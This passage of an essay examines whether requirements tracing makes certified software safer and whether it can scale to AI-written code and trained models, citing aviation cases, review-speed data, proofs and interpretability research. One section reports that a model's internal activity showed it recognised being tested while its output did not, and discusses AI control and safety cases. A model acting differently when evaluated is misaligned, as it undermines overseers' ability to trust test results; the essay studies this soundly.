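Patrick Rempel and Mäder then looked for the same effect in finished software. In medium-sized and large open-source projects, they measured how well each component's existing links supported a particular development activity and compared this with the component's defect count. In *The Benefits of Traceability During Software Implementation*, Mäder (2015) concludes that traceability "significantly affects" the defect rate, but his summary does not give the size of the effect.

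"Affects" implies causation, which is harder for a study of this kind to establish than a correlation. Suppose a careful team links 90% of its requirements and leaves two defects per 1,000 lines, while a hurried team links 40% and leaves five. The data would show fewer defects where more requirements were linked, even if the links prevented none. Researchers can adjust for a component's size, but a team's care is much harder to measure. A team that keeps complete links may also log more of its bugs, which could make tracing look less effective than it is.

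### The airliner record

Civil aviation has required tracing for decades and has an excellent safety record. Rushby wrote in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, revised in 2012, that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error, at least among airlines that operate to North American or Western European standards. From reports on less serious accidents and incidents, and from anecdotal evidence, he concluded that essentially all flight software failures came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors.

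Rushby's claim that software had not contributed to a fatal airliner crash is out of date, because the MCAS flight-control software contributed to the two 737 MAX crashes. MCAS worked as specified, though, so the crashes fit his second claim, that software problems in aircraft come from faulty requirements rather than faulty code. The 2025 A320 recall could be an exception, depending on whether the code or its requirements were at fault.

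It isn't always clear which kind of error caused a failure. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying to London lost power in one engine, and a second began to fluctuate, after a fuel-management computer developed a fault. A healthy backup was available but never took over. The US National Research Council's report *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) attributes this to faulty logic in the software, while Rushby counts it as a requirements failure. They can both be right if the programmers correctly implemented a requirement that did not allow for this kind of fault. This is more likely in aviation because its low-level requirements are so detailed that a mistake that would count as a coding error elsewhere may already be in the requirement.

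Programming errors still cause failures in aviation's ground systems. In September 2004, controllers at a centre in Palmdale, California, lost voice contact with aircraft because a countdown timer reached zero and shut the communication system down. The backup failed within a minute. On at least five occasions, aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. Ground systems have traditionally followed different certification criteria from flight software, but one failure is not enough to compare the two fairly.

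Even if nearly all flight software failures come from requirements, tracing may not be the reason. The National Research Council cites a study of fatal accidents in which bugs accounted for only 3% of the failures caused by developers' mistakes. That study was not limited to aviation, so requirements errors also seem to cause most such failures where tracing rules are looser.

Rushby also tried to estimate how much of the safety record DO-178B could explain. The chance that a program fails is at most the chance that it contains a safety flaw multiplied by the chance that such a flaw causes a failure. Judging by the incidents, he thought recent flight software might fail about once in 10 million hours, or more often. Developers also test the whole aircraft extensively, although DO-178B gives them no credit for it. If this testing keeps the second chance below one in 1,000, DO-178B has to account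 only for the rest:

1 in 10,000 × 1 in 1,000 = 1 in 10 million

On these figures, DO-178B might assure only that fewer than one level A program in 10,000 has a safety flaw. That would still be impressive, but it is far from the one in a billion that a simple reading of the record suggests. The inputs are rough guesses, and the result covers all of DO-178B, not just tracing.

### What the National Research Council found

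The National Research Council committee looked for evidence that certification schemes work and found little. It accepted that avionics software had done well compared with software in fields such as medical devices, but wrote that this record did not show any of DO-178B's processes to be "necessary or cost effective".

The committee offered culture as an alternative explanation. Engineers who know that many lives depend on their code tend to be cautious, distrust their intuition and value criticism. Rushby adds that airliners change slowly, that investigators study every accident and incident, and that most of the few companies in the business have long experience. In *Scientific Certification*, Rushby (2007) had described the problem with standards more bluntly as "No causal or evidential link from processes to goals".

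The committee's report cites a 2001 analysis by Andy German and Gavin Mooney of software certified to levels A and B. They found no discernible difference between the levels in the anomalies that remained, many of which were serious and related to safety. The committee used this finding mainly to question MC/DC, but both levels also require tracing down to the code, and these defects remained despite it. Nobody can tell how many more defects there would have been without tracing, because there was no group of similar untraced programs for comparison.

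The committee reported nearly 20 years ago, but Rushby held much the same view in 2012. He wrote of the approach based on DO-178B that "it is not known exactly how well it works, nor why". This is partly because manufacturers do not publish their internal data, so outsiders learn how a program was developed mainly when it fails.

### Links written for the auditor

The experiment tested links that developers could use, but many real projects don't have them. Rempel writes in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (2016) that companies rarely plan their tracing and often add it as an afterthought. People make most links by hand, and their mistakes often go unnoticed.

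Rempel describes an analysis by Mäder and colleagues of trace data that medical device companies had sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Every submission attempted to follow the FDA's guidance, but almost all had serious deficiencies. Some lacked whole kinds of link, and others had missing or redundant links. Some links were at an unsuitable level of detail, which made their purpose very hard to see. Mäder supervised Rempel's dissertation, so this evidence of poor tracing comes from the same researchers who report its benefits.

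Adding traceability links later may not be possible. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) describes work by researchers at Blekinge Institute of Technology with a large telecommunications company, where links were generally lacking and rebuilding them was slow and mostly impossible. The company was not building certified aircraft software, but engineers in any field would struggle to reconstruct a reason that a colleague never wrote down.

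The paperwork for security certification is often written after the software. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, a software company typically hires a contractor to read the existing code and documents, then write the documents and tests that the scheme requires. According to the National Research Council, the evaluation of Windows 2000 cost many millions of dollars and continued for about three years after the product's release. For Windows Server 2003, Microsoft worked to identify likely attacks and analyse the code during development. That version had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities of Windows 2000, even though it had not yet been evaluated.

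Microsoft made this comparison itself, and the scheme covers much more than tracing, but the comparison is still a warning about documents that people write after making the decisions. Supporters of tracing could fairly reply that bad links only show what happens when companies ignore the rules, and don't count against tracing done well. But regulators also have to consider what companies do when a rule requires a complete table.

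### What tracing costs

The cost figures for certified software do not separate tracing from the rest of the work. In one survey that the National Research Council cites, 75% of respondents called the cost and time of MC/DC substantial or nearly prohibitive. The council also quotes a 2002 article in which Peter Amey wrote that the SPARK language helped Lockheed cut its formal FAA test costs by 80%, because developers removed most errors before testing began. Amey worked for Praxis, which sold SPARK tools.

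Other vendors have an interest in this question. LDRA's *Addressing the Challenges of Certifying Next-Generation Flight Software* describes the cost, time and effort of certification as "rising dramatically". itemis, which sells tracing tools, promotes them with the results of Mäder and Egyed's experiment. That doesn't make the results wrong, but the experiment did not include the work of creating the links.

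Tracing can take years to save as much time as it requires, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a team spends 400 hours recording and reviewing the links for one component, and a typical change takes 20 hours. If the links save 24% of that time, they save 4.8 hours per change, or 3.8 after the hour spent updating them. The team would need about 105 changes to save the 400 hours it spent, which would take more than ten years at ten changes a year. With figures like these, saving time is a weak argument for tracing, and the stronger one is that fewer changes go wrong.

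High costs can also make software less safe. Rempel describes what engineers call the Big Freeze, in which assessment and certification cost so much that companies find it hard to change a certified product. The National Research Council notes that delays in testing and certifying patches often leave medical devices exposed to malicious software. Good trace links could shorten these delays by showing what needs retesting, but a large trace table could lengthen them if someone has to correct it after every change.

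### Four ways tracing could help

Tracing could make software safer in four ways, and the evidence for each is different:

| What tracing may do | Example from the gear warning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show that developers implemented what people intended | L2 has no code, so the horn would never stop | Clear logic for missing code, weak evidence for wrong requirements |
| Expose code that nobody asked for | The bench-mode line has no requirement | Clear logic and individual cases, but no controlled test |
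| Locate the effects of a change | A new altitude limit leads to line 2 and its tests | A controlled experiment for correct changes, little for safety |
| Make named people read the design and answer for it | A reviewer signs that L1 follows from H1 | Indirect |

The case for tracing is strongest for locating the effects of a change, because Mäder and Egyed's experiment tested something close to it. The possible benefit is large. The FDA studied 3,140 recalls of medical devices between 1992 and 1998 and blamed software for 242 of them. In 192 of those (79%), developers had introduced the defect during maintenance. Nobody knows how many of these defects better trace links would have prevented. No comparable experiment has tested whether links lead engineers to reopen a safety assessment.

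An empty cell in an accurate trace table reveals missing code. Links are less useful when the requirement is wrong. Rushby suspects that the weak point lies between the system requirements and the high-level software requirements, where DO-178B already required links. Tracing requirements back to the people and reasons behind them might help more. *The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability* (2022), a literature review and survey of practitioners, finds that the benefits depend strongly on the people, their tasks and the project.

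Analysts on the HETE-2 and Darlington projects made useful discoveries about unrequested code, but they did so by measuring coverage or comparing the code with its specification, not by following trace links.

Making people read the design may be the most valuable of the four and is the hardest to measure. An engineer who has to explain why L1 follows from H1 must read both and think about altitude, sensors and pilots. This fits the National Research Council's explanation that the standard works partly by encouraging a careful culture. It also fits Rushby's concern about manufacturers outsourcing software to companies without a tradition of safety culture, since those companies could produce equally complete tables with much less thought. But a careful culture could also improve safety without trace links.

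### Studies that could settle the question

Comparing defects in level C and level D software would not isolate the effect of tracing. Only level C requires links down to the code, but it has 36 more objectives than level D in total, including structural coverage, and any of them could explain a difference in defects.

A randomised trial would be more informative. Researchers could give engineers the same small control program, requirements and tests, with three kinds of planted fault: a missing function, an unrequested function, and a changed requirement that invalidates a hazard rating. One group would get accurate trace links, another would get links with as many mistakes as real projects have, and a third would get none. All three would have the same amount of time to find the faults.

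If engineers without links found 60% of the faults and engineers with accurate links found 75%, researchers would need about 150 independent results per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need somewhat more results if each engineer supplied several. Such a study would be larger than Mäder and Egyed's experiment, but a regulator or a large manufacturer could easily fund it.

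A similar trial could test whether the benefit comes from having the links or from making them. Half the engineers would receive finished links. The others would write the links themselves, give a reason for each one and sign it, and the trial would record the extra time this took. If the second group found many more of the planted faults, the reading required to make the links would matter more than the finished links, and a company that automated the linking would lose much of the benefit.

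Crashes are too rare for a trial of this size to measure tracing's effect on them. Manufacturers' records would help more. For each fault, a company could report whether a trace link led to the affected item, whether the link was correct and whether anyone followed it. Regulators could collect the reports and publish them without company names. The reports would need to include faults that engineers caught before release, because failures alone would show only where tracing did not help.

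## Whether tracing can keep up with AI-built software and AI-designed models

If tracing helps partly because people have to read requirements and code, it can cover only as much software as they have time to read. AI can now write far more code than a company's engineers could inspect, and it can help design trained models that nobody can read.

### How long a million lines takes

In a formal inspection, reviewers read code slowly and look for errors. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), which draws on research into inspecting ordinary programs, gives a suitable rate as about 100 to 200 lines an hour, in sessions of no more than two hours. At 150 lines an hour, one person would need about 6,700 hours to read a million lines once. That is about seven and a half years of reading for four hours a day, 220 days a year.

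A team of four would spend about 27,000 hours in total, but *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) cites an analysis in which teams of four found 29% to 108% more errors than teams of three.

AI can produce much more than a million lines. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs totaled about 180 million lines, according to the Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026).

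| Software | Approximate lines | Hours for one person to read it once |
|---|---|---|
| HETE-2 satellite control program | 6,000 | 40 |
| Darlington shutdown software | 26,000 | 170 |
| Sizewell B protection system | 100,000 | 670 |
| A million lines of AI-written code | 1 million | 6,700 |
| Boeing 787 flight software, by a common estimate | 6.5 million | 43,000 |
| Claude's proofs | 180 million | 1.2 million |

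Aircraft makers handle millions of lines of code by spreading the work over many suppliers and several years. An AI agent that wrote 1,500 lines an hour would keep ten reviewers busy, and a company can run many agents at once.

Reviewers at level A must check the low-level requirements and the tests as well as the code. At Darlington, comparing the code with its specification took about 35 person-years. At that pace, a million lines would take about 1,350 person-years.

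### What reviewers miss when they hurry

Reviewers could simply read faster. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* cites measurements that Russell published in 1991 of how often inspectors found errors at different speeds. The last two columns apply his figures to a million lines of similar code:

| Lines read per hour | Share of lines in which inspectors found errors | Hours needed | Errors found per hour |
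|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7% | 6,700 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 1.5% | 2,200 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8% | 1,300 | 6.0 |

At 750 lines an hour, the inspectors would save about 5,300 hours and miss about 29,000 errors that slower readers would have found. But they would find about as many errors per hour as before, so a manager who tracked only that rate wouldn't notice the missed errors. Some of the drop in errors found may be because people read clean code faster.

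*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports a similar gap at one organisation. Developers who read their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14% of the defects, while colleagues who read it at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68%. Besides reading more slowly, the colleagues were checking someone else's work, and developers tend to overlook their own mistakes.

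In practice, reviewers often work near the fast end. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) recorded about 630 lines an hour, including blank lines and comments, and described this as consistent with industry experience. A large case study on CMCrossroads recommends reviewing 200 lines at a time and never more than 400. AI can make this limit harder to keep. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), changes from the coding agent Claude Code were about eight times the median size of the other groups' changes and waited longer for a first review.

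### How much AI-written code people review

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which others can review before it goes in. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined AI agents' pull requests in two large datasets. In one, 79% went into the program without any outside comment or review, and in the other, 49% did. Whoever ran the agent may have read the code first, but that person is closer to an author than to an independent reviewer. Among contributors without special privileges, the odds of human review were 64% lower for changes written by an agent, after adjusting for the change's size and the project's popularity.

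In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of agents' pull requests received a review, a slightly higher share than for people's pull requests in the same projects. But AI agents did most of the reviewing. People took part in only 42% of those reviews, or about 30% of all the agents' pull requests, though some people may also have read the code without leaving a comment.

DO-178C requires a record of reviews like this, so a certified project cannot skip them. The figures describe programmers who were free to choose whether to review, but a reviewer under the same pressure could sign the record after a quick glance.

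Telling reviewers where code came from may help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which people searched and verified more when a label identified code as AI-made. Their mental workload also rose, so the label would make a shortage of reviewers worse. AI assistance has not clearly relieved the shortage. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports a controlled study in which expert developers who worked from AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

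*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents will replace human inspection and that less will be lost than people expect. It cites research at Microsoft which concluded that everyday reviews rarely catch deep logic errors and mainly help people share knowledge and keep code maintainable. *Not All Agents Are Equal* adds that in popular projects, agents' changes showed signs of security weaknesses no more often than people's. Together, the papers make a fair case against everyday review, but a weaker one against slow inspection, which found 68% of the defects at the organisation above. They also don't address whether code matches a reviewed requirement.

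### Four ways to read less

Engineers have proposed several ways to avoid reading everything. Each one replaces some reading with trust in something else:

| Proposal | What people still review | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Review only the requirements | Requirements, and perhaps tests | That the tests will reveal code that does something else |
| Let machines check the links | Flagged links and a sample of the rest | That the checker notices the writer's mistakes |
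| Prove the code | The specification and its assumptions | The proof checker and the formal model of the processor or language |
| Limit what may be built | All the critical code | That the other code cannot interfere with it |

Robert C. Martin, who wrote a well-known book on writing readable code, announced in July 2026 that he no longer read the code his agents wrote and relied on tests and other checks instead. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, was sceptical at first, but then reasoned that reading code had never been foolproof and that a process run by AI would only need to do better than one run by people. He does not think it does yet. He also points out that missing tests leave software underspecified, and that a court can still punish the person who approved a release if the software harms someone.

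How much time this saves in certification depends on which requirements people read. The gear warning's three low-level requirements are about as long as its five lines of code, so reading them instead of the code saves almost no time. Reading only H1 saves a lot, but it amounts to applying level D's tracing rules to software at every level, and the forgotten bench-mode line could get through.

Machine checking could greatly reduce the amount of code people have to read. Suppose 1,000 of a million lines link to the wrong requirement, and an AI flags 20,000 lines that include 900 of them. People could read the flagged lines in about 133 hours. The other 100 wrong links would remain among the 980,000 unflagged lines. If reviewers read a random 1% of those lines, they would expect to find one wrong link. They could then make a rough estimate of how many remained, but they would not find most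 of the others.

An AI that creates links as well as checking them could mislead the people who rely on it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that links a minor change to the wrong issue. If the developer accepts the link without checking it, other agents may summarise the change in the wrong context and choose reviewers with the wrong expertise. Some companies leave the final decision to people. According to *Who Approved This?* (2026), Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but do not approve any. A company seeking certification would also have to deal with correlated errors between models and the lack of a way to qualify them.

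Proof is the only one of the four that avoids the reading problem at full scale. A program called Rocq checks Claude's proofs, so nobody needs to spend 1.2 million hours reading them. According to OpenNET, the project converted existing tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that the libraries would not fail on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The proofs cover compiled code, so they would also expose errors introduced by the compiler. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed.

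But most of these proofs concern memory errors. The bench-mode line would pass, since silencing a horn does not corrupt memory. It is closer to a logic bug, in which software breaks a possibly unwritten rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for.

To rule out the bench-mode line, somebody has to specify when the horn must sound, and AI makes mistakes in specifications too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which an AI had to translate into formal language the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The AI declared *x* a whole number, and since no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, a prover could accept the false conclusion. A contract for the gear warning would have the same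 flaw if it applied only to altitudes both below 1,000 ft and above 2,000 ft, because any code would satisfy a contract that never applies.

Such mistakes are common. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an AI's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% faithfully expressed the original. In another, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if specifications need experts, but their examples are easy to check. They also mention seL4, the core of an operating system. Experts spent years on its specification, and a proof shows that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do exactly what the specification requires.

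The last option is to build less critical software. Five people who each inspect code for 880 hours a year can read about 660,000 lines once, or 330,000 if two people must read every line. A company could limit its critical software to what its inspectors can read and use AI freely elsewhere. Nuclear designers already keep protection systems small and separate from plant control. AI might help, since it lowers the cost of writing a small program for one job instead of adapting a large one that does many.

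### When an AI designs the model

For trained models, the volume problem can come from the number of attempts. Suppose an AI agent designs the runway model by trying 2,000 combinations of network, data and training settings, and tests each result on the same 4,600 images. A model with a true error rate of one in 1,000 has about a 1% chance of making no mistakes on those images. If all 2,000 models have that error rate, about 20 will get perfect scores by luck.

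An inspector who saw only the chosen model and its perfect score would think the evidence was much stronger than it was. A complete training record would show the other 1,999 attempts, so the inspector could ask for a test on new images. Tracing is useful here even though it doesn't explain any of the model's weights. It would be less useful for explaining why the agent preferred one design, unless the agent had reasons that people could check.

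### Fitting the rules to frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. Their developers already produce documents and tests that resemble parts of certification:

| In certified software | Nearest equivalent for a frontier model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Published specifications of behaviour | They cannot settle the right response to every request |
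| Tests drawn from requirements | Evaluations | They sample a tiny part of what users ask, and the model may recognise a test |
| Trace data | Training records | They connect data to a version of the model, but not to a particular behaviour |
| Links from requirements to code | Interpretability | It explains parts of a model's activity |

The mismatch in requirements is the most serious. H1 specifies what the horn should do at every altitude and gear position. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describe how the companies want their models to behave, have to cover open-ended tasks and leave much to judgement. If a user asks how to disable a landing gear horn, the model should help a mechanic with a faulty horn but not a saboteur, and two careful reviewers could disagree about what it should do when the user's purpose is unclear. Adding rules would help with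 this case, but users keep bringing tasks that nobody foresaw, and people buy these models largely because they can handle such tasks.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the proposed Issue 3 of EASA's concept paper puts artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do almost any task, outside "the boundaries of what can presently be certified". The draft covers large language models but strictly limits how critical their function may be. A company could therefore propose a language model for a defined job in an aircraft, with requirements for that job, but could not ask EASA to certify a general assistant for whatever the crew might want.

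A model may recognize that it is being evaluated, a problem that ordinary software tests don't have. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for turning a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model writes a description of the activity, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. When Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, it found cases where the internal activity indicated that the model recognized a test, although its output did not mention this. If a model behaves differently in tests, no programmer wrote that behavior, unlike a test mode in conventional software.

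A frontier model learns from an enormous collection of text, and any answer may depend on much of it. An engineer can use training records to trace a bad answer to a version of the model and its training data, but that leaves far too many documents to search.

### Interpretability as the missing link

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models into understandable components and describe how they work together, which might have let reviewers connect those components to the specification. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now prioritises work likely to improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and safety teams need help now to investigate bad behaviour. Models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading the models'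 output.

Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams still study the inside of models, but a complete explanation is no longer either team's main goal. The newer tools are useful for monitoring but less suitable as trace links, partly because the training method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used does not directly reward accurate explanations.

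Other researchers are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that his company, Goodfire, can now understand most neurons, the individual units of a network, in models with up to trillions of parameters. He blames earlier failures mostly on weak tools and fixable problems in network design. testingthewaters (2026) praises the work in a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs.

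Even if Cammarata is right, explaining units one by one would again leave reviewers with too much to read. If a model had ten million units and a reviewer spent one minute checking each explanation, checking them all would take about 167,000 hours. The reviewer would then have to work out the units' combined effect, as with the gear warning network, where a plausible label for a single unit turned out to be wrong.

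The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, hopes to avoid this by calculating how often a model will fail. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes software that would detect structure as training adds it to the model, and use that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, even if nobody had ever seen one. If this worked, it could provide evidence about extremely rare failures, which Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot do. So far it is a research programme, and the estimate would still depend on an accurate description of the inputs the model will receive.

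### Guaranteed safety and safety cases

Two proposals for frontier AI borrow from safety engineering. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the AI will satisfy the specification within that model. The same year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted safety cases to advanced AI. In a safety case, a company might argue that its AI cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the AI can be trusted not to cause one.

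Supporters can point out that neither proposal requires anyone to understand every weight. If a company argues in a safety case that its model cannot cause serious harm, an outside reviewer can also look for tasks that the company's evaluations left out.

Critics think the comparison with aircraft and reactors is too optimistic. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough to prove that an AI will not cause serious harm. Julian and Kochenderfer could prove their collision avoidance networks safe because a few equations describe how two aircraft move, but no comparable equations describe how a person will use a chatbot's advice. Safety cases have a related weakness. Regulators of reactors know what the equipment is for and can draw on decades of accidents, while developers of frontier models often discover a model's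 abilities after training it.

This criticism is strong against guarantees for a general assistant, but weaker when the AI produces something with a defined job. A frontier model could design the gear warning, and a prover could check the resulting program against a contract that people had reviewed. The model would not run on the aircraft, so nobody would need to certify it.

### What tracing can still do at each scale

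The four ways tracing could help do not all fail at the same point:

| What tracing may do | Small critical program written by AI | Millions of lines written by AI | Trained model with one task | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show that developers implemented what people intended | Yes | Yes, where proofs connect code to reviewed requirements | Only through tests of the whole model, or proofs for small ones | Only for narrow, precise rules |
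| Expose behaviour nobody asked for | Yes | Partly, since tools find missing links more easily than wrong ones | No | No |
| Locate the effects of a change | Yes | Yes, if the links are accurate | It identifies affected versions and assumptions, but not changes in behaviour | It identifies affected versions |
| Make named people read the design and answer for it | Yes | For requirements and samples of code | For requirements, data and test results | For the specification and the safety argument |

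As conventional code grows, tracing continues to work best for finding what a change affects, because a computer can follow a million links as easily as a hundred. It fails much sooner at getting people to read the design, well before the code becomes too complicated for anyone to understand. A company can hide this failure by collecting reviewers' signatures faster than they can read. Regulators could check by asking how many lines each reviewer approved and how many hours that took.
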